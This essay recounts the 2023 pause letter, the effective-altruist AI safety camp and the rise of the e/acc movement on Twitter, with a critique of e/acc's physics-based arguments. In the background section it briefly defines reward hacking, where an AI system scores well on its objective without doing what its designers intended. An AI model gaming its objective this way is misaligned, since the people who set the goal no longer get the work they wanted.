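# The March 2023 AI pause letter and the rise of effective accelerationism on Twitter/X

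## The two camps and the question

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, above all artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible with little regulation. It began in 2022 among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023), where its best-known founder posted as Beff Jezos. By the end of 2023, prominent investors had put "e/acc" in their profiles, and the US Secretary of Commerce had publicly warned against the attitude behind it.

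In March 2023, about ten months after the first e/acc posts, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (the pause letter). The Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

The pause letter and the rise of e/acc are easily told as one story, in which safety campaigners asked for a halt and people who disliked the idea needed a movement to rally around and found e/acc already available. Much of that story can be checked, but only by someone who knows roughly what each camp believed and where it came from.

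### AI safety, existential risk and effective altruism

AI safety advocates argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, so people should slow it, regulate it or make it safe first. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines of general, human-like ability. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, restated this worry as a list of engineering problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted.

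Campaigning developed alongside the research. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), the Future of Life Institute was founded in May 2014, and many AI experts signed its first open letter, calling research on making AI robust and beneficial important and timely. Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) highlights two conferences, in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar in California in January 2017. The Asilomar meeting led to a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. The Institute had therefore been writing open letters for most of a decade before the pause letter. The pause letter gave people a reason to object, which a call for more research rarely does, because it asked for work to stop.

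Some of the advocates worked in the AI industry. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence declaration that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it while running two of the laboratories building the most powerful systems.

The danger in question is existential risk, which Bostrom first defined in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom did not count either as existential because humanity could eventually recover. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord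 estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, and attributed about ten percentage points of that to AI whose goals do not match those of its makers.

Nobody has a way to measure the risk, so Ord's number is a considered judgement, which is a large part of why the quarrel with e/acc was so hard to settle. If the chance of disaster from AI is one in ten, a six-month delay would be worthwhile for even a modest reduction in that risk. If the chance is negligible, as e/acc's supporters generally held, the delay only means losing six months of medicines, wealth and knowledge. Accelerationists could also appeal to the second half of Bostrom's definition, since a civilisation that gave up on technology might lose its potential too.

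Effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of effort or money, supplied much of the money and many of the people. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how EA organisations rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness (how big a problem is, whether money can help, and how little others already spend). In the early years this mostly favoured cheap, well-tested health measures such as mosquito nets and deworming pills. Many of the organisations later turned from global poverty towards AI. One argument for this was longtermism, the view that present decisions should give much more weight to the welfare of people in the far future than they do now.

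Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, illustrates the turn. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the foundation, explained why he would not recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI-risk group. By 2015 the foundation had made AI safety a priority, and Karnofsky credited an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with changing his mind. Taillandier and colleagues report that the foundation spent over $270 million on safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023, and that $30 million of this went to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Their interviews also revealed considerable unease. One researcher who had followed the longtermist argument still hoped it was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". EA and AI safety advocacy overlap, but many effective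 altruists went on buying mosquito nets, and many people who feared AI had no connection with EA.

By the time of the pause letter, EA's reputation had suffered badly. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was its most famous example of "earning to give", the idea that one may do the most good by making a fortune and donating it. In 2022 the FTX Foundation's Future Fund put large sums into EA and longtermist causes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* credits that money with helping bring those ideas into the mainstream. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund ended; a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The scandal hurt EA's reputation as well as its funding, because EA presented itself as a more careful and honest way of doing good, and its most celebrated donor had made his money by deceiving his customers.

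How far the damage spread is harder to establish. A month after the collapse, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the movement, wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) that EA was under scrutiny for its association with the scandal and that its ideology was now driving the research agenda in AI. As a critic, she had reason to press the point, so her article is better evidence of how opponents could now use the scandal than of public opinion. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the AI safety community as "still going strong" after the bankruptcy.

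Gebru belongs to AI ethics, a loose community that focuses on documented, present-day harms such as discrimination and often disagrees with people who worry about extinction. She complained that EA was helping to create a race to spread harmful systems, whereas an e/acc supporter would have accused the same people of holding AI back. Hostility to AI safety advocacy is therefore not enough to identify someone as part of e/acc.

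### Accelerationism before e/acc

The other half of e/acc's name comes from accelerationism, a family of theories holding that capitalism and technology should be intensified. The British critic Benjamin Noys coined the term in its current sense as a criticism. His retrospective *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) defines it as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thought to break through to a future beyond capitalism. This definition fits one wing of accelerationism better than the other.

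Nick Land, the philosopher whom most accounts treat as the source of contemporary accelerationism, led a small and eccentric research group at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. His 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes capitalism as a runaway feedback loop in which commerce and industry feed each other at an increasing speed. Land and later e/acc both call the combined process of markets and technology techno-capital. On the usual reading of his work, the process ends in machine intelligence that outgrows humanity and will not serve human purposes, and he saw no reason to resist it.

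The left had its own version of accelerationism, set out in the "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams. According to Henkin's *Accelerationism and Acceleration*, the website Critical Legal Thinking published it in May 2013. Srnicek and Williams wanted to keep the technology that capitalism had built and use it to move beyond capitalism. Online, the left faction was called l/acc and the right faction r/acc. According to the website 421, both claimed to have originated the movement, and Land readily joined the arguments on Twitter. An "unconditional" camp, u/acc, came later.

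People put "/acc" labels in their Twitter profiles years before e/acc existed. Xenogothic's *How Green Was My Velocity* (2019), a blog post about an attempt to add environmentalist variants of accelerationism, quotes a tweet mocking the letters that "panicked crypto-leftists" put before "/acc" in their bios. In the same thread, Land, posting as @Outsideness, complained that accelerationism was supposed to do away with moral exhortation, and added, "Increasingly dewy-eyed Virtue Accelerationisms are probably inevitable."

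E/acc arrived less than three years later. It kept Land's picture of techno-capital as a single self-improving process, but held that the process is good for conscious life and that people ought to help it along. Land had described something that would happen whatever anyone wanted, while e/acc offered a programme with members and opponents. Noys places it in the right-wing branch, as the version that has reached the upper levels of the corporate world, and notes that its goal is to spread human consciousness, or whatever replaces it, through the universe. Because that goal allows for human consciousness being replaced, e/acc seems closer to Land than its cheerful tone implies. Land has expressed support for e/acc.

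*e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry on the internet culture site Know Your Meme, explains the name as a play on effective altruism, the other camp, and finds its earliest known uses on 31 May and 1 June 2022. That was before FTX collapsed and before ChatGPT was released. The FTX scandal may have made effective altruism an easier target, but the founders of e/acc had already chosen it as one.

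### How a label spreads on Twitter/X

A Twitter account has a fixed handle, such as @BasedBeffJezos, and a display name that its owner can change. The display name appears beside every post and reply, so adding "e/acc" to it advertises the movement whatever the owner is writing about. A tag in the profile text is less conspicuous, but anyone who clicks on the name will see it. Both kinds of tag are free and commit the owner to little.

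Quote-posts, which republish someone else's post with a comment on top, spread a label beyond the people who like it. The comment is often hostile. When a safety researcher with 50,000 followers quotes an e/acc post to ridicule it, those followers see the post, and some will side with its author. Confused users spread the label too. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records that several users responded to the founding announcement in May 2022 with "What the f*** is e/acc", which put the term in front of new readers.

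Twitter Spaces, which are live public audio conversations, don't reach many strangers, but they help turn listeners into regulars because people come to recognise one another's voices and can be invited to speak. According to Know Your Meme, e/acc's communities formed mainly in Spaces, while the manifestos circulated on Substack, a newsletter service.

Twitter's software ranks the feed by predicting which posts a user will react to, and it mixes in posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The code that the company published at the end of March 2023 gave a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. Posts that start arguments collect replies, so a short, provocative label with an obvious opponent had an advantage over a long, reasonable essay.

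Opposition could help e/acc grow, so the quarrel over the pause letter plausibly helped it, though the same process would have amplified any other quarrel. The e/acc tags in users' names are an awkward way to measure the effect. People may add one out of conviction, as a joke or to please an investor, and profiles don't show past names.

### Two questions and three claims

The first question is whether opposition to the pause letter drove e/acc's growth in 2023. The second is whether the movement defined itself mainly against AI safety advocacy. People tend to answer both at once by saying something like "e/acc was a reaction to the pause letter", which combines three claims that need different evidence.

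The March 2023 letter did not create e/acc, which Beff Jezos had announced in May 2022. One could still argue that the letter made e/acc a movement of any size, but that is a claim about its growth.

The growth claim, that the letter made e/acc spread faster than it otherwise would have, is much harder to test. Testing it requires some idea of how fast the movement was growing beforehand and some way to separate the letter's effect from that of other events. OpenAI released GPT-4 only about a week before the letter came out, so anyone who joined e/acc in April 2023 might have been angry about the proposed pause, excited by the new model, or both. A graph of the movement's growth would look the same in each case. Better evidence would be newcomers who gave the letter as their reason for joining, or a jump in attention around arguments with its signatories. Later events, such as the extinction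 statement in May and the investors' endorsements that summer, could also have contributed to the growth.

Another claim is that the letter gave e/acc its identity, a sense of what it was for and whom it was against. This doesn't depend on how many people the letter brought in. The name e/acc is evidence against the claim, because a pun on effective altruism (EA) already implies an opponent. But in May 2022 many people still associated EA with mosquito nets, and mocking it did not necessarily mean rejecting the case for AI safety. The letter may have turned a general dislike of earnest philanthropists into a specific position on AI policy.

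The second question is therefore partly independent of the letter. E/acc could have had an enemy from its first day and still have been mainly about energy, economic growth and the spread of intelligence beyond Earth. One rough test is how much of what its members wrote would still have had a point if nobody had ever argued for slowing AI down.

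## How e/acc began, May 2022 to early March 2023

### A newsletter post and a tweet

The founding post and the first tweets about e/acc appeared within a day or two of each other. On 31 May 2022 a writer called "swarthy", who tweeted as @zestular, published a long definition of effective accelerationism on Substack. According to Know Your Meme, swarthy was already correcting misconceptions, mainly that e/acc was the same as effective altruism or right-wing accelerationism. At about the same time @zestular, Beff Jezos and a third user, @creatine_cycle, took credit on Twitter for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys".

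Jezos announced e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack" by its members) in a tweet that called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and hoped that readers would join "this new endeavour". The New Atlantis reports that he has since admitted the tweet was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly message meant to get a reaction. Some of his peers liked it, but the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was now just a buzzword, and Timnit Gebru, the critic of effective altruism, called the people behind e/acc "absolutely bonkers".

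E/acc's audience seems to have stayed small for the rest of 2022. Know Your Meme's examples of its spread include a June tweet joking about a flag for the movement, which got just over 200 likes in ten months, and two tweets from consecutive days in October, which got about 170 and 200 likes in six months. Ordinary jokes on unrelated subjects can get as many. The site's editors chose these examples by hand, so more popular tweets may exist.

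### Energy, life and a theorem with the wrong name

On 10 July 2022 Jezos and another founder, who posted as bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that they described as "quickly put together" after many conversations. It is the fullest early statement of what e/acc stood for. The argument begins with the physics of living matter and ends with a case against regulation, and each step depends on the one before.

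The first step concerns free energy, which is energy that can do work, such as sunlight, food or fuel. Using it up produces entropy (roughly, disorder), usually as waste heat. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter constantly supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that are better at absorbing that energy and releasing it as heat. He called this dissipative adaptation and suggested that life began this way. According to the Penn Program in Environmental Humanities' *Fuel Cuts, Part 2*, in 2017 England published two experiments supporting the hypothesis.

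Jezos and bayeslord take this much further, writing that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. In their account, living things copy themselves because more copies use more energy, so evolution is a special case of the same principle. Intelligence is a faster version of evolution, because an animal that can spot patterns learns where the food is within its own lifetime, while a species without that ability has to wait for natural selection.

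England built on a theorem that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It applies to small systems, such as a single molecule, that an outside force drives from one state to another at a temperature T. If the force does work W, and ΔF is the least work the change could have taken, then the path the system follows is exp((W − ΔF)/kT) times as likely as the same path run backwards, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The surplus, W − ΔF, escapes as heat, so a change that wastes a lot of energy is very unlikely to undo itself. Matter that is constantly shaken and heated passes through many arrangements, and England suggested that it gets stuck in the ones that took the most energy to reach.

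The word "exponentially" comes from Crooks's theorem, where it describes a comparison between a path and its own reverse, but Jezos and bayeslord use it to compare whole futures of the universe. When England compares two possible outcomes, the answer also depends on how stable each one is and how easily matter can get there, and either of these can outweigh the energy spent on the way. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the claim in the Notes to England's paper "Statistical Physics of Adaptation". A commenter on the post quotes a different paper, from 2015, in which England warned that his idea should seem "too simple an idea to be true", partly because rare events in which far less energy than usual escapes can dominate the calculation. Nothing he worked out comes close to showing whether a country with strict rules on AI will be using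 less energy in a thousand years than a country without them.

Critics found the name of the theorem easier to attack. Jezos and bayeslord say that dissipative adaptation follows from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", but there is no such theorem. Crooks's annotated bibliography, *On the Fluctuations of Dissipation* (2010), lists the Jarzynski equality of 1997 and the Crooks fluctuation theorem of 1999 separately. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is a third, older result. According to *Fluctuation-Response Relations* (2015), it means that a collection of particles in equilibrium responds to a small push in the same way as it settles after its own random fluctuations.

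Crooks's theorem implies Jarzynski's, which leads to the fluctuation-dissipation theorem for small disturbances. But the fluctuation-dissipation theorem applies close to equilibrium, and Jezos and bayeslord's argument requires life to be far from it. Molly White, a long-standing critic of the technology industry, thought the phrase was worse than careless. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she argued that the scientific vocabulary seemed designed to impress technologists, who trust things that sound scientific "even if it's nonsense". She may be right that it impresses them, but the mistake does less harm to the argument than the mockery suggests. Writing "Crooks fluctuation theorem" would correct it, and the argument would still have the larger problem of jumping from molecules to civilisations.

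### Markets, variance and control

Jezos and bayeslord extend their argument from single organisms to what they call meta-organisms, meaning companies, states and other groups whose members act together. In their account, these groups compete for resources, and under capitalism resources tend to flow to the groups that are useful to civilisation as a whole. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* therefore treats capitalism as a form of intelligence that finds energy and "utility" in the world and uses them to keep civilisation growing. A footnote credits Land with the idea.

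In its modest form, this claim is familiar and respectable. Prices get bread delivered to a city even though nobody knows everything the city needs for breakfast. But the argument uses "utility" in two senses. Markets reward whatever people will pay for, while the argument holds only if they reward whatever is good for civilisation. The two differ whenever a purchase harms someone other than the buyer. For example, a power station that pollutes a river may still attract a lot of capital.

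Jezos and bayeslord next apply a theorem from biology to companies, cultures and products. The geneticist Ronald Fisher showed that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate that depends on how much its members differ in fitness. If half the firms in an industry grow by 2% a year and the other half by 4%, average growth is 3%. Because the faster firms make up more of the industry each year, that average initially rises by about 0.01 percentage points a year. If half the firms don't grow at all and the other half grow by 6%, the average is again 3%, but it rises by about 0.09 points a year. Tripling the spread makes the improvement nine times as fast. Once the slow firms have dwindled away, the spread is gone and the improvement stops, so an economy needs a constant supply of new experiments.

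That is a good argument for letting people try things. But fitness in Fisher's sense means success at multiplying, so what spreads may not be worth having. The theorem also assumes a population, in which selection works because successes replace failures. This only works if the failures don't destroy everyone else too. In the conversation with Andreessen, Jezos accepted that more variance brings "more potential for downside" and said that it brings more upside as well. An AI safety advocate could accept the argument for start-ups and still object that there is only one humanity, so no competitors would survive an existential catastrophe to learn from it. The disagreement is about whether AI could cause such a catastrophe, which Fisher's theorem doesn't address.

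Jezos and bayeslord then argue that control from the top is bound to fail. Regulators work with crude models of what their rules will do. Information reaches them late and in garbled form, and societies are chaotic, so small errors grow. Even perfect surveillance wouldn't help, because officials would still have to think in terms that people can understand, and the system is too complicated for that. A hierarchy is also fragile, since corruption at the top spreads to everything below. Controllers respond to these difficulties by suppressing variance, which makes society easier to manage and worse at adapting. So when a new technology appears, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* recommends that the free market work out what it is good for, in preference to "fear-mongering", and contrasts this approach with that of the "anti-AGI factions of EA". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means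 AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.)

Much of this is true of detailed planning, but it is less convincing against simple limits, which don't need a model of the whole society. A speed limit works even though nobody can predict the traffic. If chaos prevents anyone from foreseeing the distant effects of a regulation, it also prevents anyone from foreseeing the distant effects of leaving AI alone, yet Jezos and bayeslord are very confident about those. Like governments, a few dominant companies can reduce variance, as the founders recognised. In March 2023 Jezos complained about leaving the design of AI to "200 researchers" in San Francisco when millions of people could be experimenting.

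As an example, he said that during the pandemic China set one policy for the whole country, while American states tried different ones and so found the best balance sooner, with less damage to the economy. The example fairly illustrates how variance produces information, but it omits much that bears on whether the American approach worked better, including more than a million American deaths.

### The "will of the universe"

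Finally, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* defines e/acc as "having faith" in this process of adaptation and hurrying it towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity". E/acc's supporters aim to follow the "will of the universe", towards bigger and cleverer civilisations that find more free energy and turn it into utility on an ever larger scale. Since most free energy lies beyond the solar system, intelligence will have to travel, and Jezos expects it will need to leave biological bodies to do so. He and others in the group call themselves post-humanists, and the founders claim no particular loyalty to the biological form. They tell readers not to worry about highly intelligent machines with no inner life, because such "zombies" would lose out to conscious rivals. They give no reason why consciousness should be an advantage, and if it isn't, the process they want to speed up could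 fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing.

Here the argument shifts from what physics favours to what people ought to do, and the wording helps to hide the shift. It starts with matter converting free energy into entropy and ends with civilisation converting free energy into utility. Physics covers at most the first of these, and nobody favours producing entropy for its own sake. A forest fire produces it quickly, for example, but people don't consider the fire good for that reason.

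Even if the universe did favour energy-hungry civilisations, it wouldn't follow that anyone should try to bring them about. One reader made this point in a comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer on the grounds that her death is the "will of the universe" and her body will return useful nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil.

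A defender of e/acc could reply that values evolve too, and may be right that cultures that prize growth will outlast those that don't, but a person who expects a value to win can still think it a bad one. The founders also face a difficulty that Land pointed out years earlier when he complained about moral exhortation. If the process is as strongly favoured as they believe, it is hard to see why it needs supporters, or why a few regulators are such a threat to it.

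Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *What's the deal with effective accelerationism (e/acc)?*, raised similar objections. One, who used thermodynamics at work, could find no connection between the second law and a mission to speed up technology, and advised e/acc's supporters to argue from plain optimism about technology instead. Another compared the philosophy to a mistake that AI safety researchers worry about in machines. Someone notices that energy use tends to go along with the things people like, adopts it as a convenient measure, forgets that it was only a measure, and becomes willing to sacrifice those things to raise it. This second comment comes from the opposing camp, but it is fair. The strongest reason for wanting more energy and technology is that they have made people healthier, richer and freer, and that reason no longer holds once machines replace the people.

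### The Space of 3 March 2023

In early March 2023 Jezos and bayeslord explained themselves in a Twitter Space to Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Amjad Masad, who runs the programming platform Replit. A third-party transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (pmarca is Andreessen's Twitter handle), is dated 3 March, 19 days before the date on the pause letter. The date fits the conversation, since Masad mentions that someone had put an AI model's weights on a file-sharing network that day. The model was Meta's LLaMA, which leaked at the beginning of that month.

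The two founders said e/acc grew out of conversations on Twitter Spaces. Jezos had studied physics and gone through a nihilistic phase, which he got out of by thinking about where life and intelligence were heading. He made some anonymous accounts and spent his time in Twitter Spaces, where he met bayeslord. Their conversations drew five or ten people, perhaps twenty, at three or four in the morning. "We started ripping on EAs and AI safety," he said, along with the "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control everyone else's lives, and "we bonded over that". Effective altruism was popular, so they decided to "troll them a bit". Jezos thought "Zesty", evidently @zestular, came up with the name, but Zesty had drifted away from Twitter and wasn't there to confirm it.

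According to bayeslord, he and Jezos spent a month or two setting out beliefs that many people already held but had no word for, then attached a "joke label", which went viral. He said they were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals on LessWrong, and found that being hard to pin down left critics with little to attack. E/acc claims to follow from thermodynamics, but his candid account suggests that people joined because they recognised an attitude, and that few had checked the argument.

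Jezos also said that e/acc came out of the frustration of talented engineers at big technology companies, who were "crushed by top-down bureaucracy" and needed to hear that they could resign and start something of their own. He seems to have had himself in mind. Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, though the public would not learn this until December 2023. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Ep 76* of his podcast, introduced Verdon as a physicist who had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, Google's research laboratory, before starting a computing company called Extropic. In the Space, Jezos said he wanted to build hardware for AI that didn't depend on existing chip supply chains. That plan gave him a financial interest in keeping regulators away from computing power. This doesn't make his beliefs insincere, but his listeners had no way to take it into account.

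E/acc was also a reaction to despair about AI. Jezos said that gifted friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much about AI risk, and that he had heard of suicides. He described e/acc as a "viral ideology of positivity", designed to make people build things and support one another.

For bayeslord, e/acc began with politics. He had read Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and discussed it with Jezos "last January", probably January 2022. In what he admitted was a very loose paraphrase, it recommends a world government with predictive policing and a "global panopticon", meaning surveillance of everyone. The paper actually argues that if some future invention made mass destruction easy, civilisation could survive only with much stronger policing and global government. Bostrom treats this as one consideration to weigh against the obvious dangers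 of such powers. The combination of this idea with money worried bayeslord. Sam Bankman-Fried was gaining political influence at the time, and bayeslord thought such a government was becoming more plausible too quickly. "I just don't want to live in a panopticon," he said. This fear is more ordinary than anything in the Notes, and more people probably share it.

Andreessen wasn't sure he counted as a full effective accelerationist, but he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He said other accelerationists, on the left and the right, wanted to speed things up to break them, whereas he wanted more growth because people needed it. He thought the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, which deprives people of the gains they would otherwise have had and turns politics into a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. His argument didn't depend on entropy or on intelligence leaving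 the human body, but when he asked whether it was e/acc, Jezos answered, "Nailed it."

Andreessen had also made up his mind about AI safety advocates before the pause letter, though the letter may later have made him more outspoken. He compared the idea of a few intellectuals in San Francisco or Oxford choosing the best path for civilisation to communism. He pointed out that Lenin had spent decades writing things that hardly anyone read before events, and German money, put him in charge of Russia. He concluded that people should "beware of scribblers", and thought that Europe's regulators in particular might take up such ideas.

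### How big the movement was

The transcript is good evidence for opinions but much weaker evidence for events. Whoever typed it left some speakers unnamed and replaced some passages with dots, so the exact wording is uncertain, and a reader can't hear which remarks were jokes. It doesn't give the audience size. Jezos and bayeslord were also describing their own success, nine months on, to a sympathetic billionaire. The modest numbers of likes in 2022 are a reason for caution about bayeslord's claim that the label went viral "very quickly", though a phrase can become familiar within a small circle without any single tweet doing very well.

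Masad's remarks are more useful on this point because he liked the movement and had no obvious reason to make it sound small. He told the founders that they seemed to dominate the other offshoots of accelerationism, but he also called e/acc "still kind of a nerdy thing" and regretted that nobody had a catchy answer to the fear of AI killing everyone. On this evidence, e/acc at the start of March 2023 was a niche movement with unusually good connections, whose founders could get an hour or more of conversation with one of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley. The New Atlantis reports that in another Space that month, the musician Grimes told the founders that they were "freaking people out" and that powerful people were watching.

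The founders also expected a fight over regulation. Towards the end of the Space, someone asked what the other side was proposing. In reply, bayeslord mentioned licences for training AI models and for holding large amounts of data or computing power. He agreed that people had also suggested regulating the chips themselves, which he considered the most fragile point in the industry. He thought effective altruists hoped to get some regulation, but that the serious ones did not expect anyone to step in and shut AI down.

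## The pause letter and the accelerationist reply, March to May 2023

### Grimes's warning

On 11 March 2023 Jezos and bayeslord argued about AI safety with the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz and others on the technology podcast Moment of Zen, in the episode *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). Their Space with Grimes took place a day later, according to the date on the transcript. Her warning that they were "freaking people out" was about e/acc's ordinary posts, and it came ten days before the date on the pause letter and more than two weeks before most people heard of the letter.

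Grimes argued in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023) that those posts would backfire. She said jokes about the futility of stopping AI were alarming people at non-profits, who then pressed for regulation. She had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to seek top-down rules, she said, because of things the founders had written. She also disliked the constant mockery of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of AI disaster, and called it "just kind of mean". Grimes described herself as "anti-doomer", but said she had met people at parties who apologised at length before suggesting that someone should find out how AI systems work inside.

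Jezos declined to tone anything down. He said Yudkowsky had been famous for years and executives listened to him, while e/acc was "just some anons on twitter". If nobody ridiculed the fear of AI, he expected the largest companies to exploit it by asking for rules that would keep out smaller competitors, a practice economists call regulatory capture. He also said that the physicists who worried an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere found out by doing "the math". That example supports AI safety advocates at least as much, because the physicists did the math before they tested the bomb, and the advocates wanted AI developers to follow the same order.

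Bayeslord was more conciliatory. He saw nothing wrong with alignment work, meaning research on making AI do what people want. He objected to licences for advanced chips, and to people who hoped that sabotage or a skirmish in Taiwan would destroy the factories that make them. Masad, who had also joined this Space, was pleased that a version of Meta's leaked model could already run on a laptop, and recalled that OpenAI had held back an earlier model in 2019 over fears that he thought had not come true. Grimes answered that a few quiet days after a leak didn't reassure her, because someone had come to her house to try to kill her a year after her home address leaked.

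### What the Institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but the public first heard of it about a week later. According to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), more than 1,100 people had signed by the night of Tuesday 28 March. The earliest discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), began at 04:04 on 29 March, and Kahn (2023) reported on the letter in Fortune at 6:30 that morning, New York time. The Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that somebody shared the text on social media before the embargo ended, and that malicious users added false names to the list of signatories. For reactions to the letter on Twitter, 28 March is a sensible date to start searching from.

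The letter called for an immediate pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, the labs and independent experts would agree on safety rules, which outsiders would audit, so that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

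The Institute proposed to judge whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount of computation used to train it, so the pause would cover any training run above a certain size. But as Akhil (2023) complained in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, OpenAI had kept GPT-4's technical details secret, so outsiders couldn't tell exactly where the threshold was.

The Institute also wanted changes that would outlast the six months, including new AI regulators, official tracking of very capable systems and of "large pools of computational capability", audits, and legal liability for harm. For e/acc this part was probably worse than the pause. In early March bayeslord had named training licences and limits on computing power as the rules he feared, and now more than a thousand people had signed something similar. Someone who thought a six-month delay was harmless could still object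 to a permanent register of who owns powerful computers.

To justify the pause, the Institute described laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, take all the jobs including the fulfilling ones, eventually outnumber and replace them, or end human control of civilisation. It said "unelected tech leaders" must not make these decisions. Jezos also disliked leaving decisions to a few people in a few companies, and had complained at the start of the month about leaving AI to 200 researchers in San Francisco. But the Institute wanted governments and outside experts to share the decision, while Jezos wanted to leave it to anyone who cared to build something.

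The Institute pointed to human cloning and the genetic modification of embryos as technologies that society had already paused. Its staff also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted certain recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. Supporters of e/acc preferred the example of nuclear power, which they believed public fear had crippled. The DNA case shows that a pause can end, but the scientists who paused were doing the experiments themselves, and none of them were competing to sell a product. The Institute answered the objection that China would not pause by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

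### Who signed, and why

The Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when the Institute asked them to sign. Early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI made image generators. It is not entirely clear when Bengio signed. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the institute he founded, gives the date as 29 March, a week after the date on the letter.

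Musk was the most famous signatory and the easiest to attack. He had co-founded OpenAI and then left it, and in mid-April a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post reported that he had incorporated a company called X.AI on 9 March and was hiring engineers to compete with ChatGPT. Opponents could now say that Musk wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up. This is a reason to doubt his motives, but it has little bearing on Bengio's.

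Counts of the letter's signatures vary. Akhil claimed more than 30,000 in a newsletter dated 31 March, and the Institute's counter has since reached only 31,810. If both figures are right, nearly everyone who signed did so in the first few days. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives more than 50,000 within two months. That total may include names the Institute later removed, but the Institute kept the list, so its lower figure is safer.

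Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it has not been peer reviewed. But they are the only people who asked a sizeable group of early signatories what they had meant. They emailed 143 of them, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Those who replied were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't, and the sample was too small to show what share of all signatories held a given view.

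Almost none of the signatories they heard from had signed in the hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and an anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. Most did not expect an apocalypse. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, people's emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies, and they thought AI was moving too fast for anyone to deal with these problems.

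These signatories had signed to get attention. Some wanted to reach regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield. Others hoped to help the AI companies, which could not slow down alone without losing ground to competitors. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave the companies "some cover" for caution and believed they had slowed a little, though he admitted this was impossible to know.

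Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed the letter, said that engineers normally try things, see what goes wrong and revise, but that with AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot". He wasn't addressing e/acc's argument for variance, but he came close to answering it.

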